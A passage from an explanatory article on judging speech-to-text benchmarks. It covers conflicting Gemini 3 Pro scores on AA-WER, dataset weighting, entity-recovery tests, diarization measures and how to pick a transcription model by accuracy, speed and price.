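How much the six calls matter depends on Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on AA-AgentTalk, and two publications conflict on it. The Decoder reports 1.7%. Artificial Analysis' announcement lists the best three models on that dataset as Scribe v2 at 1.6%, AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro at 2.3% and Gemini 3 Flash at 2.5%. Gemini 3 Pro is not on that list, although an error rate of 1.7% would have put it second.

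Both publications give Gemini 3 Pro an overall score of 2.9%, and Artificial Analysis gives it 1.7% on VoxPopuli. If The Decoder's figure of 1.7% for AA-AgentTalk is right, the missing Earnings22 score is (2.9 − 0.5 × 1.7 − 0.25 × 1.7) ÷ 0.25, or 6.5%. Because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 6.2% to 6.8%.

If Artificial Analysis' lists are right, Gemini 3 Pro's word error rate on AA-AgentTalk was at least about 2.5%. It is also missing from the top three on Earnings22, where NVIDIA's Parakeet came third with 4.9%. For its overall rate to be 2.9%, its rate would have to be between 2.5% and 2.6% on AA-AgentTalk and between 4.9% and 5.2% on Earnings22.

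The two versions put Scribe v2's lead in very different places:

| Dataset | Contribution to the lead if Gemini 3 Pro had 1.7% on AA-AgentTalk | Contribution if it had 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | 0.05 points | 0.45 points |
| VoxPopuli | −0.025 points | −0.025 points |
| Earnings22 | 0.60 points | 0.20 points |
| Total | 0.625 points | 0.625 points |

If we use the 1.7% figure, 96% of the lead comes from six phone calls. If we use 2.5% instead, nearly three quarters of the lead comes from AA-AgentTalk, the largest dataset and the one that developers could not have trained on.

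The higher figure, 6.5%, seems more likely. If 1.7% were correct, Artificial Analysis, which ran the test, would have overlooked the second-best model on its own new dataset. Gemini 3 Pro also had 1.7% on VoxPopuli, so someone could easily have copied the number from the wrong chart. But 6.5% would be much worse than the 4.4% that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had on the same calls.

But The Decoder's version is hard to dismiss. The Decoder originally printed a bar chart for AA-AgentTalk, and the caption names Scribe v2 and Gemini 3 Pro as the models with the lowest error rates, so its writer may have read them off the bars. The Decoder's fourth and fifth places overall also differ from the announcement's, so it may have used earlier results that Artificial Analysis later revised. And the announcement's figures can be correct only if Gemini 3 Pro narrowly missed the top three on two datasets,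 which would be a slight coincidence.

Readers can't settle the question from the current leaderboard, because it lists Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone who still has access to the older model could settle it by transcribing the six calls, since the audio and corrected references are public. The calls total 115 minutes, which would cost about $2 to transcribe at the price listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro's high setting. An error rate near 4.9% would support Artificial Analysis, and one near 6.5% would support The Decoder.

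The individual results would also show whether Gemini 3 Pro was weak on earnings calls in general or failed on one of them. If its 6.5% error rate is right, the six calls are equally long, and it matched Scribe v2's 4.1% on five of them, an error rate of 18.5% on the sixth would account for the whole gap. Leaving out about three minutes of a 19-minute call would be enough to produce that rate.

In that case, a third of all bootstrap draws would leave out the bad call and show no difference on Earnings22. Some would include it three times and show a difference of 7.2 points. The 95% interval would run from zero to 7.2 points, which is too wide to be of much use. If Gemini 3 Pro had instead been 2.4 points worse on every call, the published average would be the same, but every draw would show a difference of exactly 2.4 points.

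### Other weights

Another tester might weight the three datasets differently. The next table shows the scores recalculated with equal weights, and then with each dataset removed in turn while the other two keep their original proportions. The inputs are accurate only to 0.1 points, so the second decimal place is included only to show how close some results are.

| Weights | Scribe v2 | Gemini 3 Pro, with 1.7% on AA-AgentTalk | Gemini 3 Pro, with 2.5% |
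|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.28% | 2.90% | 2.90% |
| Equal | 2.50% | 3.30% | 3.03% |
| Without AA-AgentTalk | 2.95% | 4.10% | 3.30% |
| Without VoxPopuli | 2.43% | 3.30% | 3.30% |
| Without Earnings22 | 1.67% | 1.70% | 2.23% |

Scribe v2 stays ahead in every row, but with The Decoder's figure its lead almost disappears without the earnings calls. On that figure, Gemini 3 Pro would come first only if the calls counted for less than 4% of the score. With 2.5% on AA-AgentTalk, it would come first only if VoxPopuli counted for about 89% or more. Neither set of weights would suit a general test of English transcription.

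Scribe v2 also passes a harder test, a comparison with an imaginary model that combines the best competitor score on each dataset. Those scores are Universal-3 Pro's 2.3% on AA-AgentTalk, Gemini 3 Pro's 1.7% on VoxPopuli and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.4% on Earnings22. With the published weights, the imaginary model would score 2.7%, still worse than Scribe v2. With The Decoder's figure of 1.7% for AA-AgentTalk, it would score 2.4%, almost level with Scribe v2.

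The dataset weights matter much more for second place. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be second in a ranking based only on earnings calls, and Universal-3 Pro would be second in one based only on AA-AgentTalk, unless The Decoder's figure is right. The weights also matter in the streaming version of the benchmark, where Artificial Analysis found a different leader on each dataset. Scribe v2 Realtime was best on AA-AgentTalk with 2.8%, AssemblyAI's U3 Realtime Pro on VoxPopuli with 2.0%, and Cartesia's Ink-2 on Earnings22 with 5.3%. A developer building live captions for a parliament could reasonably rank these models differently from one building a phone agent.

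### Oh's three checks

Claims that a model is the best often rest on an average alone. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes three quick checks that need only the scores on each dataset:

- **Size of the gap.** Divide the average difference between the two models by the standard deviation of the differences across datasets. The result should be above 0.2.
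- **Share of datasets won.** The model with the better average should also win on more than 60% of the datasets.
- **Survival when datasets are removed.** Find the smallest share of datasets whose removal would cost the model its lead. It should be above 20%.

Oh applied the checks to the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards, covering language, images, audio and other kinds of data. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check. Oh also looked more closely at one leaderboard, a test covering 57 subjects, and found that failures were most common among the top ten models, which are also the most likely to be advertised as the best.

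The checks use plain averages, so AA-WER's weights play no part. Scribe v2 passes all three against Gemini 3 Pro:

| Check | Threshold | With 1.7% on AA-AgentTalk | With 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of datasets won | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Smallest share to remove | 20% | 33% | 67% |

The result can't fail the removal check here, because the smallest possible removal is one of three datasets, which is already 33% of them. With The Decoder's figure, removing Earnings22 leaves both models at exactly 1.7%. This counts as losing the lead, but the result still passes.

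Winning two of three datasets isn't much of an achievement either, because unless there is a tie, one of any two models always wins at least two, and it usually has the better average as well. Oh also cites a stricter recommendation of 75%, which Scribe v2 could meet only by winning all three. Even that would be weak evidence, because one of two equally good models would win all three a quarter of the time.

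The check on the size of the gap is more informative, but it measures how consistent a lead is across datasets, and a consistent lead can be tiny. A model ahead by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 points would score 2.3, although no customer would notice the difference. The check also doesn't account for how much audio each result is based on. With only three datasets, the bootstrap on speakers and calls is the better test, and Oh's checks are mainly useful for catching a model that ranks first because of a lucky result on one dataset. Under The Decoder's figure, Scribe v2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro would largely fit that description, yet it would still pass Oh's checks.

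### Hosts, dates and versions

A confidence interval calculated from one set of transcripts accounts only for the choice of recordings. It doesn't include the variation that arises because the same model can transcribe the same audio differently on another host or another day.

Whisper Large v3's error rate ranges from 4.1% to 10.1% depending on the host, the widest gap on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, but smaller gaps are common. Deepgram's Nova-3 has an error rate of 5.2% from Deepgram and 4.8% through the telecoms company Telnyx. Whisper Large v3 Turbo has 4.6% on Groq and 5.5% on Telnyx. These differences of 0.4 and 0.9 points are about as large as Scribe v2's lead in February. The leaderboard lists Scribe v2 only from ElevenLabs, so its customers don't face this uncertainty, but a company choosing an open model has reason to test the host as well as the model.

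Artificial Analysis probably doesn't rerun the accuracy test very often. In late October, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, *语音转文本 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, still had the older list of models. A month later, those models had exactly the same error rates, while nearly all their measured speeds had changed. The company publishes medians of repeated measurements for speed but describes nothing similar for accuracy, so each error rate may come from a single run. That would be a weakness for models whose output varies from run to run, like those that Lee and colleagues tested on meetings.

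The score of StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese company StepFun, changed much more. StepFun released the model on 15 September 2026, according to Yicai's *阶跃星辰发布Step Audio 3系列模型* (2026). A week later, Artificial Analysis announced on X that it had taken first place with 1.7%, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). By late October, the leaderboard listed it at 2.5%, behind Scribe v2. The Japanese edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *音声文字起こしAIモデル・プロバイダーランキング*, showed the same figure in mid-November.

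Artificial Analysis' version history lists no reason for the change in score. A new scoring rule is unlikely to be the cause, since the last listed change to the normaliser was in May and the older StepAudio 2.5 ASR stayed at 4.7% throughout. StepFun may have changed the model behind its endpoint, or Artificial Analysis may have corrected a mistake or used different settings in a second test. The score moved by 0.8 points within about five weeks, which is more than Scribe v2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

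Changes to the scoring rules are less worrying, because they tend to move all the models in the same direction. These are the scores before and after the two normaliser updates in spring:

| Model | February 2026 | November 2026 | Scribe v2's lead, February | Scribe v2's lead, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 2.3% | 2.2% | | |
| Voxtral Small | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
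| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.9% | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Rev AI | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |

The new rules may not explain every change, because the companies may also have updated their models. Scribe v2's lead over each of the three shrank by about 0.1 points, which could be due to rounding. A gap of 0.1 points, like the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Voxtral Small in February, could disappear after such an update.

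Anyone comparing models should therefore save every transcript along with the date, host, settings and exact model version. They can then apply a new normaliser to all the models' transcripts at once and see how much of a change comes from the scoring. Resending a few recordings each month will show whether a provider has changed the model. For a close decision, it is worth running the whole test three times on each finalist, on the same day if possible, and checking whether the gap between the models is larger than the gap between runs of the same model.

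## Checking the errors that word error rate hides

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. Suppose that a customer says "Please move the whole balance to account 99527 before Friday", reading out the account number digit by digit. The normaliser joins the digits into one number, so the reference has ten words. Two models each make one mistake:

| Transcript | Error | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
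| please move whole balance to account 99527 before friday | "the" is missing | 10% |
| please move the whole balance to account 99521 before friday | The last digit is wrong | 10% |

The first mistake is harmless. The second could send the money to a stranger.

### Values that must be exactly right

*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models transcribe entities, values such as email addresses, account numbers and doses that must be exactly right to be usable. The benchmark has 300 English workplace recordings by 85 speakers, totalling 5.6 hours and containing 1,482 entities of 26 types.

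For each recording, the researchers picked a field of work, such as billing or health administration, and the number and types of entities. They then invented a value for each entity and wrote a workplace message around these values, with help from a language model. Paid contributors read the messages aloud in a deliberate dictation style, including the symbols. For example, they read "--dry-run", an option that programmers add to a command, as "double dash dry dash run". If a reader made a mistake, the researchers had the message recorded again.

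They tested ten batch and nine streaming systems. Each system received only the audio, without a prompt or a list of expected names. The main measure is entity recovery, the share of values that someone could work out with certainty from the transcript. Differences of format are acceptable as long as they leave the value intact:

| Correct value | Transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 212-555-0104 | 212 555 0104 | Pass |
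| --dry-run | dry run | Fail, the symbols are missing |
| .env.provision.local | .env.provision | Fail, the ending is missing |
| 500 mg | 500 micrograms | Fail, the unit is wrong |

A second measure is the share of recordings in which the system got every value right. The researchers also calculated a word error rate that accepts each value either as spoken or as written. This rate ignores punctuation, so it can count "dry run" as correct even when the entity test marks it wrong.

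These are the results for the batch systems, in order of word error rate:

| System | Word error rate | Entity recovery | Recordings with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |
| Inkling-NVFP4 | 4.9% | 84.3% | 49.7% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 5.8% | 88.8% | 60.3% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 5.8% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| OpenAI gpt-transcribe | 6.1% | 89.3% | 61.0% |
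| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 6.9% | 91.6% | 67.7% |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 7.5% | 87.6% | 55.3% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 8.2% | 90.9% | 68.7% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 9.3% | 78.6% | 37.3% |
| Inworld STT 1 | 9.7% | 83.7% | 44.0% |

Scribe v2 had only the sixth-lowest word error rate but the best entity recovery. It recovered only about ten more values than Nova-3, and Nova-3 got every value right in three more recordings than Scribe v2, so the two performed about equally well. Universal-3 Pro had the lowest word error rate but lost about 105 more values than Scribe v2.

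Even Scribe v2 got at least one value wrong in 97 of the 300 recordings, about a third. A recording has about five values. If each independently had a 91.6% chance of being right, all five would be right about 64% of the time, close to the actual 67.7%. By the same arithmetic, in a call with ten such values, all would be right only about 42% of the time.

Scribe v2 Realtime, the live version, did considerably worse. Its word error rate of 6.8% was almost the same as Scribe v2's, but it recovered only 84.0% of the values and got them all right in 46.3% of recordings. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe was the best streaming system, recovering 91.8% of the values and getting them all right in 68.7% of recordings.

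### How far the two rankings disagree

Baumgartner and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the systems' rankings by word error rate and by entity recovery. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the systems from lowest to highest word error rate gave the same order as ranking them from best to worst entity recovery, and 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation was −0.28 across the 19 systems and only about −0.1 among the ten batch systems in the table.

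Nineteen systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around −0.28 runs from about −0.7 to 0.2, which includes both a fairly strong negative correlation and none. Several of the systems also come from the same company or model family, which further weakens the evidence.

The first version of the paper reported a much stronger correlation of −0.73, based on 12 systems and an ordinary word error rate. The second version added seven systems and introduced the more flexible scoring, so readers can't tell which change weakened the correlation. The large gaps between individual systems, such as the one between Universal-3 Pro and Scribe v2, are better evidence that word error rate can mislead a buyer.

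Scoring also affects an example from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Zhong and Bezzam point out that Whisper Large v3 and Parakeet both have a word error rate near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper recovers 87.31% of the values and Parakeet only 78.81%. With the flexible scoring, Whisper's word error rate is 5.8% and Parakeet's is 9.3%, so Whisper does better on both measures.

### A language model as judge

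OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each value was recoverable, and gave a reason and the relevant transcript passage. People checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. Even if that sample was random, GPT-5.5 could still be wrong in up to about 1.5% of cases, more than the gap between Scribe v2 and Nova-3. The sample also covered only the first 12 systems.

Hugging Face uses a different judge, the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The two judges differ by 0.3 points on Whisper and 0.2 on Parakeet. The small differences are reassuring, especially because an OpenAI model judged a test in which an OpenAI system came first, but two models are a small sample.

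All seven researchers work at Besimple AI, which paid for the study and has a commercial interest in seeing its benchmark adopted. They released the recordings, the judge's instructions and the systems' outputs, so others can check the scores.

### Which values models lose

Web addresses, commands, email addresses, file paths and postal addresses make up 18% of the values but account for just over half of the failures:

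| Type of value | Median recovery of the 19 systems | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47% | 66% |
| Command | 52% | 78% |
| File path | 55% | 71% |
| Postal address | 55% | 78% |
| Email address | 63% | 80% |

The systems did much better on numbers, dates, amounts and measurements, recovering 93.7% on average. A company whose callers mostly give dates and amounts can therefore expect better results than the overall figure, while one that collects email addresses should expect worse. Since even the best system failed to recover one email address in five, an agent should spell the address back to the caller. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest checking amounts and units automatically before the software acts on them.

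Like word error rate, entity recovery doesn't measure how serious an error is. A wrong dose and a wrong file path each count as one failure, so a hospital would have to score doses separately. The recordings are also scripted, as in AA-AgentTalk, so results will probably be worse on live calls.

### Measures based on meaning

Other measures are meant to capture whether a transcript reads well and keeps the meaning. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, compared several of them with human preferences. They transcribed recordings from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, with four systems and made 1,000 comparisons, each with the reference and two different transcripts. Without hearing the audio, 119 participants chose the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand.

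The participants agreed unanimously on 48% of the comparisons, and the researchers used only those 481 to judge the measures. Random guessing would match the human choice half of the time. Word error rate matched it in 75.5% of the comparisons (about 363), and character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters, matched it in 86.3% (about 415). The difference between the two measures is too large to be due to chance.

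Character error rate probably does better because it penalizes small errors less. If a model writes "requests" for "request", word error rate counts the whole word as wrong, but a reader barely notices. Word error rate also often gives two short transcripts the same score, so it can't be used to rank them.

The two meaning-based measures use a language model to turn text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BERTScore compares the two texts piece by piece. SemDist makes one list for each whole text and measures the distance between the two lists. The best versions of both beat word error rate. BERTScore did not beat character error rate, and SemDist did so only by a small margin that could be due to chance.

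Some of SemDist's small lead may be luck, because Sharma and colleagues tried many language models and settings on the same comparisons and reported the best result. They recommend reporting character error rate by default, with a meaning-based measure as a second check. This is sensible advice for notes and captions, although the study used recordings of clearly read books, fairly old systems and only the cases on which people agreed.

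It is poor advice for account numbers. The example sentence at the start of this section has 60 characters, including spaces. Leaving out "the" and its space counts as four edits, a character error rate of 6.7%, while the wrong digit counts as one edit, or 1.7%. The harmless mistake now counts four times as much as the dangerous one. SemDist would probably not help either, since changing one digit barely changes a language model's representation of the sentence.

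### How dictation fails

The comparison of live dictation systems by Mansoor and colleagues sorts errors by where they show up. This matters because different errors need different remedies, and some have nothing to do with the model:

| Where the error shows up | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Whispered words are missing | 26–32% of words for four systems, at most 3% for the other seven |
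| Output format | "7" comes out as "seven" | 68% of such numbers for Qwen3-ASR, 45% for GPT-Live-Transcribe |
| Language handling | The non-English part is lost when the user selects only English | 86–99% of recordings for three systems |
| Before the model | The app discards speech as silence | Whisper's error rate on whispered speech rises from 10.1% to 51.4% |

Zoom Scribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same word error rate on messages recorded in a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate was 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's was 8.8%. Most of Zoom's additional errors were missing words, which are easy to overlook because the remaining text may still read well. Both AssemblyAI models cut off at least the last three words of four of the 16 whispered messages.

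One person recorded all 16, so the researchers repeated the test with 107 speakers from a public collection. The same four systems again left out whispered words, this time between 7% and 31% of them. Whisper, which had done well on the first test, left out 10%, so the split between systems is less clear than the first test suggested. Scribe v2 Realtime's error rate rose only from 1.3% on normal speech to 1.5% on whispered speech, though the test used a single well-known passage that systems may have seen in training.

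Names hardly affect the average. They made up less than 2% of the words in the English messages. Deepgram's Nova-3 wrote 81.4% of the words in names correctly and 91.1% of other words, but this gap added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate. Nova-3 was the only system with a gap too large to be due to chance.

Someone who dictates an email also has to correct capital letters and punctuation, which the usual normaliser removes. When the researchers counted errors in these, error rates in the quiet room rose to between 8.8% and 22.8%. Scribe v2 Realtime's rate, scored against the script, rose to 21.9% with its default setting and 9.0% with its clean-up setting.

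The errors that arise before the audio reaches the model come from a voice activity detector, a program that decides whether a sound is speech. When the researchers let one detector, Silero, discard everything it classified as silence, it discarded much of the whispered speech before Whisper received it. With another detector, TEN, the error rate was only 10.7%. Qwen3-ASR missed words for a similar reason. When the researchers relaxed the speech detection in their own installation, the share of words it missed fell from 32.2% to 5.7%.

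Sending all the audio can also cause errors. The Whisper service that transcribes complete files returned text for all ten recordings without speech, mostly "you" or "Thank you for watching." A test set needs some recordings like these to reveal the problem, and they have to be scored separately because word error rate can't be calculated when the reference has no words.

Mansoor and colleagues work at a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own speech-to-text model. They left that model out of the comparison and released their code, English recordings and transcripts.

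### Accents, noise and age

An average over many speakers can hide a group whose speech a model transcribes badly. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) criticises the public datasets on the Open ASR Leaderboard as dominated by North American and British English. The leaderboard has since broadened its coverage with Hugging Face's private sets and recordings from the company Liva AI, the latter announced in Bezzam's *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Hume AI runs another leaderboard that has separate datasets for accents, emotional speech, background sound and dialogue, and scores names, numbers and codes separately.

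In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow measured how accents and noise affect finished voice agents. A simulated caller asked 12 agents for things like a flight change, and a task counted as complete only if the agent left exactly the right data in the database. The tests with a French accent, café noise or both used 90 scenarios, each run three times.

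Seven of the agents were cascades, in which a speech-to-text model writes down the caller's words, a language model decides what to do, and a third model speaks the reply. Three were speech-to-speech models, which process the sound directly. These are the average falls in completed tasks:

| Condition | Cascades | Speech-to-speech models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | 10 points | No significant fall for any model |
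| Café noise | 10 points | 4 points |
| Both | 19 points | Less than 5 points |

In a cascade, the language model receives only the transcript, so a misheard booking code stays wrong unless the agent asks again. The results fit this explanation. Across the seven cascades, the share of names, dates and codes transcribed correctly had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. Systems that transcribed less than 70% of these details correctly completed an average of 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

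The seven systems also used different language models, so their results can't prove that better transcription caused the better performance. The most successful cascade combined a version of Scribe v2 Realtime with Gemini 3 Flash and completed 74% of the tasks on clear audio, as many as the best speech-to-speech model. Bogavelli and colleagues tested only one accent, spoken by a synthetic voice, so a company with Nigerian or Indian callers would need its own recordings to test the systems.

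Age can matter more than accent. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents an open model trained on children's speech. The model's word error rate is 5% for children aged 12 and over, about 10% for ages 5 to 11, and 31% for ages 3 and 4. OpenAI's Whisper did worse in every age group. A general benchmark is therefore little help to someone building a reading tutor for small children.

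### Other languages

AA-WER covers only English, so first place is weak evidence of accuracy in any other language. Mansoor and colleagues tested 11 language and dialect sets with 20 clips each. Most systems had error rates below 10% on the European languages and Mandarin. On Hindi, error rates ranged from 2.6% to 34.6%, so the choice of system matters a great deal there. On Emirati Arabic, every system had an error rate of at least 48.8%. Some of those errors may be correct words spelled differently, since Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

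A model can also recognise the words but write them in the wrong script. Qwen3-ASR wrote 17 of the 20 Urdu clips mostly in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, even though the researchers had selected Urdu. Zoom had no setting for Urdu and wrote 19 of the 20 in Latin letters. In the word error rate, these errors look the same as misrecognised words. A tester who reads a few transcripts will find the real cause in minutes.

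Speech-to-text models can also drop a language when a recording mixes two. The researchers joined English clips to clips in ten other languages and dialects, and counted a language as lost if fewer than a fifth of its words appeared in the transcript. When only English was selected, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Nova-3 and a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings. When both languages were selected, they still lost it in 33% to 46%.

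Scribe v2 Realtime lost one of the two languages in 62% of these recordings when both were selected. By default, it confirms a whole recording as one block of text. It lost far fewer languages when set to confirm the text at every pause. The joined clips changed speaker as well as language, which is harder, or at least more unusual, than one person switching languages mid-conversation, so the exact rates may not carry over to that case.

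### Who said what

A transcript can have every word right and still attribute a promise to the wrong person. Speaker labelling, also called diarization, needs its own measure. Artificial Analysis uses word diarization error rate, or WDER:

WDER = (words under the wrong speaker + missed words) ÷ scored words in the reference

A word counts as missed if the model detects no speaker when the word is spoken. If a conversation has 200 scored words and the model assigns 12 to the wrong speaker and misses four, the rate is 16 ÷ 200, or 8%.

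WDER measures only whether the model assigned each word to the right speaker. A misheard word assigned to the right speaker counts as correct, and an invented word isn't counted at all because it isn't in the reference. WDER therefore has to be used alongside word error rate.

Artificial Analysis prefers WDER to the older diarization error rate, which measures stretches of time. With commercial services, those stretches have to come from the service's word timestamps, so the older rate mostly measures how accurate those timestamps are.

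The company doesn't tell the models how many people are talking. It calculates WDER separately for conversations with two people, three or four, and five to eight, and its overall index is the plain average of the three rates. A model with rates of 3%, 6% and 15% would have an index of 8%, although someone who records only two-person interviews would see 3%. Readers can get a better estimate from the group that matches their own recordings.

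### Which measure to add for each use

A company can check for wrong values, wrong names or missing words by marking the important items in its reference transcripts and counting how many each model gets right. About 200 items are enough to reveal large differences. If a model gets 90% of them right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93%. The test needs many more items to distinguish two models that are a couple of percentage points apart.

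| Use | Measure to add to word error rate | What to check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | WDER for the usual number of speakers | Names, decisions and who agreed to what |
| Captions | Missing words counted separately, and character error rate | Whole phrases that disappear, and punctuation that makes captions hard to follow |
| Voice agents | Share of calls with every needed value right, with results for each type of value and accent | Email addresses, codes and corrections by the caller |
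| Dictated messages | Error rate that includes capitals, punctuation and number format, scored against the intended text | Cut-off endings and quiet speech |
| Medical records | Exact recovery of drug names, doses and units, each scored separately | Lost negatives such as "no" or "not", and text written during silence |
| Legal records | WDER, and word error rate against a verbatim reference | Missing passages, and guesses where the speech is unintelligible |
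| Services in several languages | Error rate for each language, and the share of recordings in which a language is lost | Translated text and the wrong script |

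## Choosing a model for a particular job

A company that needs a speech-to-text model should start from the current ranking. In late November 2026, Scribe v2 was seventh on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, level with one of Mistral's newer models:

| Model | Company | AA-WER | Speed factor | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | 20 | $2.82 |
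| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | 56 | $3.33 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | 342 | $1.67 |
| Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview | China Telecom | 2.0% | 16 | $1.51 |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.1% | 49 | $4.00 |
| Zoom Scribe V2.1 Pro | Zoom | 2.1% | 188 | $5.83 |
| Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 2.2% | 86 | $3.67 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.2% | 83 | $3.50 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.3% | 161 | $1.67 |
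| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (High) | Google | 2.8% | 9 | $18.15 |

The speed factor is the length of the audio divided by the time the service takes to return the transcript. At a factor of 20, an hour of audio takes three minutes to transcribe.

The leaderboard is worth checking again before choosing a model, because three of the six models ahead of Scribe v2 (Scribe v3, Xing-Audio4.0 and Zoom Scribe V2.1 Pro) were not on it in late October. A difference of one place is also weak evidence that one model is better. Alibaba leads Scribe v3 by 0.2 points, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.15 points between two equally good models, even before allowing for clustered errors.

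### How first place changed hands

Scribe v2 was still first on 2 April, when Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) listed its word error rate as 2.3%, ahead of Voxtral Small and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.9% each. By 2 June, Alibaba's model had taken first place with 1.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026). Scribe v2 therefore led for at least six weeks but less than 15.

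StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR took first place in September, but its score later changed, and Alibaba was first again by late October. In November, ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 entered in second place.

Scribe v2 fell from first to seventh because its competitors improved. Its own word error rate went from 2.3% to 2.2%. A customer who was satisfied with its transcripts in February has no reason to think they have got worse.

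### Microsoft's claim to be the most accurate

On 3 September, Microsoft published a post with its claim in the title, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026). The leaderboard supports none of the three superlatives on its own:

| Claim | Microsoft's basis in September | Leaderboard in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | First on FLEURS, with an average word error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages | Two models had lower error rates, and one had the same |
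| Fastest | Up to 10 times as fast as leading competitors | Four of the 68 entries were faster |
| Cheapest | $0.10 per hour of audio | 17 entries were cheaper |

Microsoft's accuracy claim was already doubtful for English on the day the company made it, because Microsoft said in the same post that the model ranked second on AA-WER. Alibaba's model was ahead of it, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription*. Microsoft ran the FLEURS comparison itself and did not name Alibaba among the competitors in its post.

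Both rankings can be correct, since FLEURS covers 60 languages and AA-WER only English. A company with customers in many countries has reason to take the FLEURS result seriously, although FLEURS is public and developers could have trained on it. AA-WER is more relevant to someone who transcribes only English.

In April, Microsoft AI's *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) made a similar claim, calling MAI-Transcribe-1 the most accurate model in the world across 25 languages. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth for English the same day.

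In early December, Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*, still listed the model as second on AA-WER, although Scribe v3 had already passed it. The page now explicitly bases its "most accurate" claim on multilingual benchmarks. It attributes the FLEURS result to version 2.1, but its table of models lists only version 2, so a buyer should ask which version the endpoint runs.

Microsoft's more modest claim, about the combination of accuracy and speed, is much better supported. No other model was both as accurate and as fast as MAI-Transcribe-2. The four faster entries in November had error rates between 3.4% and 5.2%.

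### Accuracy, speed and price

A buyer can first rule out many models because another model is more accurate, cheaper and faster. Few models are best on all three measures, so the buyer then has to decide how much money and waiting time better accuracy is worth.

A buyer can rule out a model if another is at least as good on error rate, speed and price, and better on at least one of them. Economists call the remaining models the Pareto frontier, a term that often appears in vendors' announcements.

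MAI-Transcribe-2 eliminates Scribe v2, since it has a lower error rate, is four times as fast and costs less than half as much. It doesn't eliminate Scribe v3, which is slower and dearer but slightly more accurate. Applied to all 68 entries in the November table, the rule leaves 12. Four of these are the first four models in the ranking. The other eight have much higher error rates:

| Model and host | AA-WER | Speed factor | Price per 1,000 minutes |
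|---|---|---|---|
| Resonant-1, Reson8 | 3.4% | 350 | $22.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview (Minimal), Google | 3.4% | 92 | $1.10 |
| Voxtral Mini, DeepInfra | 3.8% | 52 | $1.00 |
| Whisper Large v3, fal.ai | 4.1% | 117 | $1.15 |
| STT Batch English VFast, Modulate | 4.2% | 38 | $0.42 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3, Together AI | 4.5% | 628 | $1.50 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo, Groq | 4.6% | 400 | $0.67 |
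| transcribe-03-2026, Cohere | 4.6% | 219 | $0.00 |

The rule can keep a model that is poor value. Resonant-1 remains only because it is about 3% faster than MAI-Transcribe-2, even though it costs 13 times as much and has a much higher error rate. It is best to treat such a small difference in speed as a tie.

It can also exclude a model that suits a particular job, because it uses only three measurements. Scribe v2 had the best entity recovery of the batch systems in VoiceCodeBench, which did not include MAI-Transcribe-2. A company that collects email addresses or account numbers should therefore keep Scribe v2 on its list. A company that can't send recordings to an outside service needs a model with downloadable weights, such as Voxtral Small (2.8%) or Whisper Large v3 (4.1% on its best host).

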